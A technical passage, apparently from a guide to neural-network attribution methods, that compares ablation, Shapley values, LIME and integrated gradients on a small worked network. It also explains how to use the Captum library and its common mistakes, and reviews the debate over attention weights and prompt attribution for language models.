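| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Who gets the +1.377 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added alone | −1.377 | −0.222 | −5.199 | −6.798 | neither |
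| Ablation | 0 | −0.222 | −3.822 | −4.044 | x1 and x3 both get all of it |
| Shapley values | −0.689 | −0.222 | −4.510 | −5.421 | x1 and x3 get half each |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −0.222 | −5.199 | −5.421 | x1 |

All of these rows are correct, but each method measures something different. Ablation measures what would happen if one feature were missing from this input, which is what someone considering removing a sensor needs to know. Shapley values measure how much each feature adds on average when the features are added in random order. Integrated gradients measures how the change in output builds up as all the features grow from the baseline together. Along that path h2 is always on, so x1's two effects cancel throughout. If the output were just a weighted sum of the features, with no interactions, every row would be the same.

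### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and uses the simple model's weights as scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with these steps for photographs:

1. Divide the image into *superpixels*, regions of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies. For each, pick at random how many regions to keep, then which ones, and grey out the rest.
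3. Run the network on every copy and record the class probability.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ is the *kernel width*.
5. Choose at most K regions and fit a weighted sum that predicts the network's output from which of them are present.

The fitted coefficients are the scores. With a small σ, copies that lack many regions count for almost nothing. On the three-input network, one can fit all eight combinations of features and see exactly what the kernel does:

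| Weight of a copy | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every copy | −0.69 | −0.22 | −4.51 |
| Halves with each missing feature | −0.46 | −0.22 | −4.28 |
| Falls to a tenth with each missing feature | −0.13 | −0.22 | −3.95 |
| Limit of an ever narrower kernel | 0 | −0.22 | −3.82 |

The first row matches the Shapley values because only two features interact in this example. The last row matches ablation. A user who changes σ therefore changes what the scores measure, usually without noticing.

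The region size and K also affect the map. A region that covers an ear and some lawn gets one score for both. Smaller regions separate them but need more copies, because there are more coefficients to estimate. Setting K to 1 on the small network would show only x3 and leave x1 and x2 blank. The masks are random, so two runs can produce different maps. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this randomness because of the weighting, but running it again with a different random seed is an easy check.

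A weighted sum may also fit badly. On the small network, even the best equal-weight fit misses each of the eight outputs by 0.34, because no weighted sum can represent the interaction between x1 and x3. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result. They also point out that the method cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a model calls sepia photographs "retro", greying out regions, singly or together, will not reveal that the overall tint was responsible.

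### Kernel SHAP and sampling

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values applied to models. They showed that LIME's procedure yields exact Shapley values if one uses every mask, drops the limit on the number of regions, and replaces LIME's kernel with

weight of a mask = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of features present and C(n, k) is the number of masks with k features. The weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, which forces the fit to match the baseline and the input exactly and so guarantees completeness. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature or nine weighs 0.1, and a mask that keeps five weighs 0.0014. LIME's kernel favours copies close to the original, whereas this one gives equal weight to copies that are nearly empty.

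Lundberg and Lee argue for this kernel with a uniqueness proof. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy completeness, give absent features zero, and satisfy *consistency*. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its score does not fall. The proof assumes a definition of v(S), so it does not determine what should replace a missing feature.

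In practice, Kernel SHAP fits its linear model to a sample of the masks. The alternative is to sample orders of the inputs. On the small network, the scores from each order sum to exactly −5.421, but x1 gets −1.377 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest. With 25 random orders, Captum's default, the average score for x1 is typically off by about 0.14 from its Shapley value of −0.689. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

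Some methods with SHAP in their names are faster because they use backward passes, but they rely on further assumptions. DeepLiftShap averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. For ten baselines very close to zero, Captum prints (−0.005, −0.223, −5.193) on the small network, which is close to the integrated-gradients result but far from the Shapley values of (−0.689, −0.222, −4.510). Sarpong and Commey state that this kind of approximation is exact for networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs with a single fixed baseline. The small network is built this way, but with a baseline of zeros its DeepLIFT scores match integrated gradients instead of the Shapley values, so the claim is false for DeepLIFT's rescale rule.

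### The cost in model runs

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. The table shows the number of runs needed for one input, excluding the extra run on the unaltered input or the baseline.

| Method | 10 features | 100 features | 50,176 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 10 | 100 | 50,176 |
| Shapley values, 25 sampled orders | 250 | 2,500 | 1,254,400 |
| Shapley values, every combination | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | a number with 15,105 digits |
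| Shapley values, every order | 36,288,000 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁹ | a number with over 200,000 digits |

Captum's function for exact Shapley values goes through every order of the features, and its documentation advises using it for fewer than seven features. At 1,000 network runs a second, sampling 25 orders with each pixel as a separate feature would take about 21 minutes. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of pixels.

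People therefore group pixels into regions. With 100 regions, the sampled version needs 2,500 runs, but every pixel in a region gets the same score. Occlusion needs one run for each patch position, so a 32-pixel patch needs 169 runs with a stride of 16 and 37,249 with a stride of 1.

For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the user sets the number of runs. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image classifier, on 2016 hardware. Captum's *KernelShap* defaults to 25 runs, which is too few for 100 regions because a fit with 100 unknown scores and only 25 runs has many equally good solutions.

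### Inputs unlike any in training

Most classifiers are trained on natural images, so training doesn't directly constrain their outputs on photographs with a grey square added. If the score for "beagle" falls when a square covers an ear, the map doesn't show why. The network may have used the ear, but the square's sharp edges may also have activated filters that count against "beagle", or the network may have classified the square as a screen.

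Ablation still correctly shows how the network responds to an image with a grey square over the ear, but it is a mistake to read that result as the amount the ear contributed to the original score. Miglani and colleagues consider it an advantage that these methods support their scores with actual outputs on altered inputs, though they concede that outputs on unnatural inputs may not be accurate.

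The problem is more serious when more of the image changes. In Zeiler and Fergus's example, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, so the square alone did not confuse the network on that photograph. Shapley values and LIME are more vulnerable because they include copies with most regions grey, and Kernel SHAP gives some of its largest weights to copies with only one region left. A simple check for occlusion is to cover a similar area of plain background. If the score falls about as much there, the square itself is probably responsible.

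There are three common ways to make the replacement less strange, each with its own drawback:

- **Blurring** keeps the local colours and avoids a block of flat grey. But it removes little from smooth areas, and a blurred brown shape on a lawn may still be enough to suggest a dog. A blurred patch in a sharp photograph is also unusual.
- **Inpainting** uses a second model to fill the gap with something plausible. If it sees a beagle with a missing ear, however, it may draw another ear. The score then stays the same even if the network relied on the ear, and the map depends partly on what the second model learned.
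- **Sampled replacements** come from other examples in the data, and the method averages the outputs. This avoids dependence on one arbitrary colour, but a patch from another photograph leaves a visible seam. It also costs more. The course notes *SHAP Computation* estimate about ten million runs to explain 100 inputs with ten features each, using 100 sampled replacements per combination.

None of these replacements is a neutral way to represent missing input. If two reasonable replacements produce very different maps, the maps reflect the choice of replacement as well as the network. Another way to address this problem is to retrain the network on altered images, which belongs with the tests of faithfulness.

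### Replacing correlated features

*Marginal* replacement samples the missing values without regard to the remaining features, while *conditional* replacement samples only values that fit them, as inpainting tries to do. The two give the same result when the features are independent but can differ greatly when they are not. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional replacement, but Kernel SHAP in its usual form assumes that the features are independent and so uses marginal replacement.

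Suppose two features are always equal in the data, with both 0 in half the examples and both 1 in the other half. One model computes x1 and ignores x2. Another computes 11·x1 − 10·x2. The two models agree on every real example. Their Shapley values at (1, 1) are:

| Replacement | Model x1 | Model 11·x1 − 10·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (5.5, −5) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

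Marginal replacement correctly gives x2 no credit in the first model and exposes the large opposing weights in the second, but it runs the models on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Conditional replacement avoids those inputs, but because knowing x2 is enough to predict the output, it gives x2 half the credit in the first model, which doesn't use it.

A heatmap is usually meant to show what the network used, so scoring an unused feature is a worse mistake than testing the network on impossible inputs. Supporters of conditional replacement can still fairly say that behaviour on impossible inputs is irrelevant to how a model performs in use. Conditional scores are better suited to showing how much each feature reveals about the prediction. They are also harder to compute, since someone must first estimate which values go together. Software doesn't always make the choice between marginal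 and conditional replacement obvious. TreeSHAP, a fast exact method for models made of decision trees, has a marginal version and one that approximates conditional replacement.

Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping highly correlated features and replacing them together. In the example, this gives the pair a score of 0.5 under both models and never produces an unnatural input. Grouping them cannot show which of the two features the model uses, but no real example in that data could show it either.

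## Captum: running attribution methods on PyTorch models

Captum implements most of these methods in Python, from saliency maps to Shapley values. Facebook AI released version 0.1.0 as open-source software in October 2019, according to the dates on piwheels, a package index. Each method is a class, a template from which the user creates an object for a particular model, and almost every class has an `attribute` function that returns the scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues gave the methods this common interface so that users could easily compare and switch between them. Switching requires changing one line of code, but it can also change what the scores measure, as it did with ablation, Shapley values and integrated gradients on the three-input network.

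### Inputs, layers and neurons

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* sorts the methods into three groups. Primary attribution scores each input feature's contribution to the model's output. Layer attribution scores the contribution of each neuron (Captum's term for a hidden unit) in one layer to the output. Neuron attribution scores each input feature's effect on a single neuron. Most layer and neuron classes are slight modifications of a primary one, with `Layer` or `Neuron` added to the front of the name.

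| Method | Class for inputs | Some layer and neuron classes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | `Saliency` | `NeuronGradient` |
| Gradient times input | `InputXGradient` | `LayerGradientXActivation` |
| SmoothGrad and its variants | `NoiseTunnel`, wrapped around another method | |
| Guided backpropagation | `GuidedBackprop` | `NeuronGuidedBackprop` |
| Integrated gradients | `IntegratedGradients` | `LayerIntegratedGradients`, `LayerConductance`, `NeuronConductance` |
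| Expected gradients, with added noise | `GradientShap` | `LayerGradientShap` |
| DeepLIFT | `DeepLift`, `DeepLiftShap` | `LayerDeepLift` |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | `LRP` | `LayerLRP` |
| Grad-CAM | `GuidedGradCam` for the guided version | `LayerGradCam` |
| Occlusion and ablation | `Occlusion`, `FeatureAblation` | `LayerFeatureAblation` |
| Shapley values | `ShapleyValues`, `ShapleyValueSampling`, `KernelShap` | |
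| LIME | `Lime` | |

Grad-CAM is in the layer column because it scores the cells of a late layer. The user has to enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image. Summing the output of `LayerGradientXActivation` over the feature maps gives HiResCAM.

The `FeaturePermutation` class shuffles one feature's values among the examples in a batch and records how the output changes. This is a form of marginal replacement. The batch must contain several examples, because with only one there are no other values to swap in.

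### A session on the three-input network

The code below is shortened from the example on Captum's introductory page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. It builds the small network and computes attributions for its first output.

```python
import torch
from torch import nn
from captum.attr import IntegratedGradients

net = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(3, 3), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(3, 2))
with torch.no_grad():
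    net[0].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[-4., -3, -2], [-1, 0, 1], [2, 3, 4]]))
    net[0].bias.zero_()
    net[2].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[-3., -2, -1], [0, 1, 2]]))
    net[2].bias.fill_(1)
net.eval()

x = torch.tensor([[0.6886, 0.0740, 0.8665]])
black = torch.zeros(1, 3)
method = IntegratedGradients(net)
scores, delta = method.attribute(
    x, baselines=black, target=0, return_convergence_delta=True)
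```

The first half sets the weights by hand, which a user with a trained network would skip. `eval` switches the network from training to evaluation mode. The input has double brackets because Captum treats the first dimension as a list of examples, and here the list has one entry. `target=0` selects the first output, since Python counts from 0.

The scores are the familiar (0, −0.222, −5.199). To run DeepLIFT instead, a user imports `DeepLift` and replaces `IntegratedGradients(net)` with `DeepLift(net)`.

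### What the convergence delta checks

The second value that the call returns is the convergence delta:

delta = sum of the scores − [F(x) − F(x′)]

The delta should be zero for a method that satisfies completeness. Captum prints about −0.0000005 for this input, which is rounding error. The five-step sum in the saturated example has a delta of −0.2. The `n_steps` option sets the number of steps.

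The delta is in the units of the target output, so a user should compare it with F(x) − F(x′). A delta of 0.01 hardly matters if the output changed by 5, but it is half of the change if a probability moved by 0.02.

A small delta doesn't show that the baseline or the method was right. The delta stays at zero even when a different baseline reduces x3's score to zero. DeepLIFT gives different scores for equivalent networks, and the delta is zero for both. Errors in individual scores can also cancel in the sum.

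With `NoiseTunnel`, each delta is computed for a noisy copy of the input. Captum's example averages integrated gradients over four noisy copies and gets (0, −0.2647, −5.1619) for this input. These scores add up to −5.4266 instead of −5.4210, but every delta is nearly zero because each copy's scores add up to the output for that copy. Methods without completeness, such as saliency maps and occlusion, have no delta.

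### Conductance

Layer conductance divides the change in the output among the hidden units. For a hidden unit y, it is

conductance of y = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂x_i) dα

The first derivative measures how the output changes with the unit, and the second measures how the unit changes with feature i. As in integrated gradients, the integral follows the straight line from baseline to input. Each term of the sum is a *neuron conductance*, the amount feature i contributed to the output through y.

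On the small network, h1 stays off all along the line, so its conductance is 0. h2 rises from 0 to 0.178, and the output falls by 2 for every 1 that h2 rises, so its conductance is −0.356. The conductance of h3 is −5.065. These exact scores add up to the full change in the output, −5.421.

Captum's documentation shows scores of (0, −0.3488, −4.9638), with a delta of 0.1084. Both non-zero scores are 49/50 of their exact values, as if the sum had left out one of fifty equal steps. This 2 per cent error is harmless here, but a user who didn't request the delta would not know about it.

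The same page computes neuron conductance with `neuron_selector=1`, which selects the second neuron, h2, although the page's text calls it the first. The printed scores are (1.3358, 0, −1.6811), about 3 per cent smaller in magnitude than the exact values (1.377, 0, −1.733). The score for x1 is positive because x1 lowers h2, and h2 lowers the output. `NeuronIntegratedGradients` attributes the value of h2 itself to the inputs, so it gives x1 a negative score, −0.689, and x3 a score of 0.867.

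Captum has several other classes for scoring hidden units, and they can disagree completely. The table gives the exact results of three of them for the units after the ReLU:

| Class | h1 | h2 | h3 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `LayerActivation` | 0 | 0.178 | 5.065 | the unit's value |
| `InternalInfluence` | −3 | −2 | −1 | the average gradient for the unit |
| `LayerConductance` | 0 | −0.356 | −5.065 | the unit's share of the change in output |

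`InternalInfluence` ranks h1 highest even though h1 never switched on and so contributed nothing at this input. The −3 correctly shows how strongly the output would respond if h1 did switch on.

### Mistakes that produce a plausible map

A wrong target doesn't stop the program, so the user may not notice it. With `target=1`, the code above returns attributions for the second output, (2.066, 0.444, 7.799), again with a delta near zero. According to Captum's *FAQ*, a single number applies to every example in a batch. Someone who passes ten photographs with `target=0` therefore gets ten maps for the first class, whatever the network predicted for each. Passing a list of ten class numbers instead sets the target for each photograph separately. A network that returns a single number per example needs no target.

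It is just as easy to miss that the network is still in training mode. Dropout layers then set random units to zero, so the same photograph gets a different map on every run. Batch normalisation layers rescale each value using the other examples in the batch. Integrated gradients puts many dimmed copies of the photograph into one batch, so the copies would affect one another's outputs. The small network has neither kind of layer, so calling `eval` makes no difference to it.

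If the user gives no baseline, Captum uses zeros for both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Many image classifiers need normalised input, made by subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing by the typical spread. With the usual ImageNet figures, red has an average of 0.485 and a spread of 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the red value of a black pixel becomes (0 − 0.485) / 0.229 = −2.12, not zero. A user who wants a black baseline should create a black image and normalise it in the same way as the photograph.

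DeepLIFT can also give wrong scores if a model applies ReLU as a plain function. Captum replaces the gradient at each activation function with a multiplier, using *hooks*, which are extra functions that PyTorch runs whenever data passes through a module such as `nn.ReLU`. The plain function `F.relu` is not a module, so Captum can't hook it and the ordinary gradient passes through unchanged. In the saturated example, DeepLIFT would then score x at 0 instead of 1, and a delta of −1 would reveal the problem.

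According to Captum's FAQ, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and deconvolution need activations to be modules, but the DeepLIFT source code in the online documentation now also supports many plain functions, including ReLU and softmax. Creating a separate module for each activation works whether or not a method supports plain functions. It also prevents the error that usually stops DeepLIFT when a network uses the same module twice. Layer attribution doesn't raise this error, but it generally scores only the module's last use.

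Captum's source code has DeepLIFT rules for only eight common activation functions, three kinds of max-pooling and the softmax. Captum can't apply these rules to the activation functions inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, a network for sequences, so a user has to rebuild the LSTM from separate parts. A user with an unusual activation function should check the delta before trusting the map.

Captum can also have bugs. A bug report on GitHub describes an error, introduced between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, that made part of the DeepLIFT code use only the first slice of a gradient. Anyone who publishes a map should therefore give the Captum version along with the method and baseline.

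### Mistakes that stop the program

The most common error occurs with language models. A language model receives each word or part of a word as an index, a whole number that selects a row of numbers, called an embedding, from a table. The table has no row 4.001, so an index has no gradient. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Integrated gradients with captum and handmade transformer model*, one user's code failed because it converted the input to whole numbers just before the lookup, which cut the gradient's path back to the input.

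For text models, users usually apply `LayerIntegratedGradients` to the embedding layer and add up the attribution scores in each row to get one per word. If the model returns the index of a word, as an image-captioning program might, the user must explain the model's score or probability for that word instead of the index.

Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, can fail on a graphics processor with an error that the backward pass works only in training mode. Switching to training mode would remove the error but make the maps random again. The FAQ recommends keeping the network in evaluation mode and turning off cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast neural-network routines.

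Models compiled with PyTorch's JIT compiler do not accept hooks. Captum can still compute integrated gradients or ablation scores for them, but not DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, or layer and neuron attributions.

Some networks return more than one number per class. A segmentation network, for example, scores every class at every pixel. The user can select one pixel's score with a tuple of indices. To get a heatmap for a whole region, the user can write a short function that adds up the region's scores and give Captum that function in place of the network.

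### Speed and memory

Integrated gradients makes one copy of an image for each step, and Captum runs all the copies together by default. This can exhaust the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). The option `internal_batch_size` splits the copies into smaller batches, which takes longer but gives the same result. Ablation and occlusion run one altered input at a time by default, and raising `perturbations_per_eval` makes them faster if there is enough memory.

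Kokhlikyan and colleagues also divided the work among several GPUs. They explained a single 224 by 224 photograph with VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and used 2,990 steps for integrated gradients. These are the times in seconds:

| GPUs | Integrated gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.62 | 140.4 |
| 4 | 26.41 | 38.39 |
| 8 | 15.06 | 22.02 |

With eight GPUs instead of one, ablation ran 6.4 times as fast and integrated gradients only 2.8 times as fast. Kokhlikyan and colleagues give no reason for the difference. Few users need as many integrated gradients steps as the test used. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, 50 steps would take about 0.7 seconds on one of these GPUs. The test used one photograph and hardware from 2020 or earlier, so it is better evidence of how the methods scale than of how long a map takes today.

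Gradient methods need another backward pass for each output the user wants to explain, according to tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*. But ablation can record all the outputs from each run.

### Concepts and training examples

Facebook AI's *New Captum version features more ways to build AI responsibly* (2021) announced Captum 0.4, which added tools for concept-based explanation and for testing a model's robustness. These tools do not score input features. The concept method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures whether a class score depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples.

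TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate a layer's values for striped images from its values for random images. This gives a direction in the layer that stands for "striped". TCAV then counts how many zebra photographs would score higher for "zebra" if their values in that layer moved slightly in that direction. A concept doesn't have to occupy a particular part of the image, so TCAV can in principle detect reliance on an overall sepia tint, which LIME misses.

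Other tools score the training examples. TracInCP, which Captum has included since version 0.5.0, estimates how the network's error on a test photograph would change if a particular training photograph had been missing. It works from copies of the network that the programmer saved during training. Version 0.8.0 added influence functions, which estimate a similar effect as

influence = (gradient of test error) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of training error)

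Both gradients are with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. `NaiveInfluenceFunction` builds the whole matrix, so it suits only small networks. `ArnoldiInfluenceFunction` keeps only the matrix's most important directions, perhaps 50, without building the matrix itself. According to the release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, even `NaiveInfluenceFunction` only approximates the result of removing an example and retraining.

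Captum also includes two numerical tests of attributions, infidelity and maximum sensitivity, and functions for explaining a language model's response to a prompt.

### Versions and the end of Captum Insights

In July 2026, the newest version of Captum on PyPI, Python's main package index, was 0.9.0, released on 17 April 2026. It requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3, or later versions of each. Captum's *Getting Started* still lists Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.2, and recommends installing with conda, an alternative to Python's own installer, pip. The command `pip install captum` is safer, because conda users may get an old release. Anaconda's own channel had 0.9.0 by May 2026, but the conda-forge channel still offered 0.7.0, from December 2023, in June.

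Older tutorials often use Captum Insights, an interactive viewer that the team retired after version 0.8.0. It let users browse examples, choose a class and a method, and see the resulting map. For models that answer questions about pictures, it also showed the total attribution for the text and for the image. Captum's *Insights* documents separate settings for preparing the input, building the baseline and converting the image back for display. These settings helped with the normalisation problem.

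PyTorch's own Captum tutorial depends on the Captum Insights viewer. In *Update Captum tutorial dependencies for Captum 0.8.0*, gtsitsik proposed pinning the tutorial to version 0.8.0, the last to include the viewer. Anyone else who wants the viewer must also stay on that version and go without later fixes to the library.

### Alternatives

Captum's main strength is its range of methods and input types, and several other libraries are narrower. *Interpreto* (2025) covers transformers, so it is a natural candidate for text. tangermeme is for DNA sequence models and has its own version of DeepLIFT. PyHealth, a library for medical models, also has its own version of DeepLIFT, which wraps activation functions to attach hooks to them. Zennit specialises in layer-wise relevance propagation and gives more control over colour scales.

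Some projects build on Captum. *TorchEsegeta* (2021), for example, combined it with LIME, SHAP and other libraries and extended the libraries' methods to segmentation networks, which would otherwise need a function to reduce their many outputs to one.

If two libraries offer the same method, a user can run both on a small network with a known answer, such as the three-input network.

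## Heatmaps over text: attention weights and prompt attribution

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words ("Palm" may become "Pal" and "m"). The model looks up an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token, and its layers then update these lists. An attention layer updates a token's list with a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text, and the weights in this average are the *attention weights*. The layer computes a score for each token and converts the scores to weights with a softmax. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "waste", "was" and "movie" become weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

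People often draw these weights as a grid, with a row for each token receiving information and a column for each token supplying it. Attention weights are not attributions, although the grid looks like an explanation because it has a number for every word and comes from inside the model with no extra computation. The weights have no sign and no target output, so a weight of 0.84 on "waste" doesn't show whether the word made the review seem worse, or whether it affected the prediction at all. There are also many grids to choose from. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, so one sentence produces 144 grids.

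### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. They mainly used LSTMs that read a text in both directions, produce a hidden state (a list of numbers) for each word, and average these states using weights from a single attention layer. They argued that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of word importance, and that different weights should give different predictions.

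Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word, then compared the rankings. On film reviews, attention had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with deletion. On posts about baseball and hockey, its correlation with the gradient was only about 0.1. A simpler network that processed each word separately reached about 0.65 on the film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's hidden states caused the low correlations, since the state at one word can contain information about all the others. They acknowledged that neither gradients nor deletion gives the correct answer, and that unimportant words add noise to the rankings.

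For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found very different weights within this limit. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital notes of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive.

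For example, suppose the score is a weighted average of one number per word. The number is −4 for both "waste" and "was", because the hidden state at "was" has picked up information from "waste", and 0 for every other word. Weights of 0.9 on "waste" and 0.05 on "was" give a score of −3.8, and swapping the two weights gives the same score.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but objected to the second, which searches for weights separately for each review. An average film review has 179 tokens, so the network combines 179 weights into one number, which gives the search a huge range of weights to choose from. The trained network might not produce any of the weights the search finds. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

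They began by replacing the attention weights with equal ones. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. That network barely needs attention, so it is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the networks from different random starting points, which changed the attention considerably on some data even without an adversary.

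For a fairer version of the search, they trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one such network had an average attention difference of 0.615, on a scale that ends at about 0.69, and an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's. They then gave the weights from each network to a simple model that sees every word without its context:

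| Weights given to the simple model | F1, film reviews | F1, diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights clearly pick out informative words, so they are not arbitrary, but the original network may not have relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution to anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation. The two papers' conclusions are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and neither paper supports treating a highlighted word as the cause of a prediction.

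Later work has not settled whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that nobody can tell whether a very different attention pattern is misleading or a valid alternative without knowing the plausible explanations for the dataset. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), adversarial training failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Naim and Asher's *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect, and proposes isolating the part of the weights that affects the output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring,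 and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the dispute mostly concerned classifiers, so its results may not carry over to models that write text.

### Attention rollout

In a transformer, tokens exchange information at every layer, so a late layer's weights refer to lists that already mix many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed *attention rollout* to trace the weights back to the original tokens. It averages the heads (the separate sets of weights) in each layer, then computes

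A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

Here W is a layer's grid of attention weights, L is the number of layers, and I is a grid with 1s on the diagonal. I represents the shortcut that carries each token's own list past the attention layer.

Suppose a text has two tokens. In the first layer, the first token's weights are (0.2, 0.8) and the second's are (0.4, 0.6). With the shortcut, they become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). In the second layer, the first token's weights are (0.9, 0.1), which become (0.95, 0.05). Its rollout is 0.95 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.05 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.58, 0.42). The second token's share is 0.42, compared with 0.1 in the last layer's attention weights, because the first layer had already mixed much of the second token's information into the first token's representation.

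Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence needs a singular or plural verb. They replaced each token with an unknown-word marker and measured the change in probability. The last layer's weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had 0.71. On a larger sentiment classifier, where they compared with gradients instead, rollout raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13. The good result may therefore not extend beyond a small model and a narrow task.

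Rollout also doesn't depend on the target output, so it gives the same map for "positive" and "negative". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the word "influence" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not for what happens to the hidden states. In models that write text, each token can draw only on earlier ones, which biases rollout towards the start unless the user corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and measured how precisely it located the answers to questions in a passage. Rollout scored 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention weights and measures the effect on the output.

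Attention weights may be more useful as inputs to an attribution method than as attributions themselves. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns to combine the weights of different heads to predict the effect of ablating parts of the text. The resulting attributions are about as good as those of methods that need far more computation.

### Attributing generated text with Captum

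Captum's language-model functions, new in version 0.7, do not use attention weights. They apply methods such as ablation and Shapley values to the prompt. A model that writes text has no single class score, so the usual target output is the log probability of a chosen piece of text, called the target string:

log P(string) = Σ log P(token k, given the prompt and the tokens before k)

A string of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02 and a log probability of −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91. Because the logarithms add, a prompt feature's score for the string is the sum of its scores for the tokens. A score of s corresponds to multiplying the probability by exp(s).

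The user can supply the target string or let the model generate it. The user must also decide what counts as a feature. Single tokens are the simplest choice, but removing "Pal" from "Palm Coast" leaves something that is not a place. Captum therefore also accepts a template with slots for words or phrases. This code, shortened from an example by Miglani and colleagues, makes five features:

```python
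from captum.attr import (
    LLMAttribution, ShapleyValueSampling, TextTemplateInput)

method = LLMAttribution(ShapleyValueSampling(model), tokenizer)
prompt = TextTemplateInput(
    "{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include",
    baselines=["Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor", "Her"],
    values=["Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer", "His"])
result = method.attribute(
    prompt, target="playing golf, hiking, and cooking.")
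```

Without the `baselines` line, Captum would replace a missing feature with nothing, and the prompt would sometimes begin "lives in Palm Coast". Miglani and colleagues published these scores for the example:

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.466 | −0.264 | −0.452 |
| Palm Coast | 1.081 | −0.876 | −0.270 |
| FL | 0.607 | −0.362 | −0.351 |
| lawyer | 0.758 | −0.197 | 0.033 |
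| His | 0.222 | −0.065 | −0.258 |

In log probability, Captum's default unit, a score of 1.081 means that golf becomes about 2.9 times as probable, and −0.876 means that the probability of hiking is multiplied by 0.42. These scores only compare Palm Coast with its replacements, which were Seattle and Boston in the code for this table, so they don't show that the model associates Palm Coast with disliking hiking. Captum's tutorial uses ablation with Seattle alone and reports the same signs for golf and hiking, explicitly as a comparison with Seattle.

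Suppose the model gives "hiking" a probability of 0.05 for Palm Coast, 0.12 for Seattle and 0.02 for a third city. Replacing Palm Coast with Seattle gives a score of log(0.05 / 0.12) = −0.88, and replacing it with the third city gives log(0.05 / 0.02) = +0.92. The colour on "Palm Coast" changes from red to green, even though the original prompt and the model's answer to it are the same.

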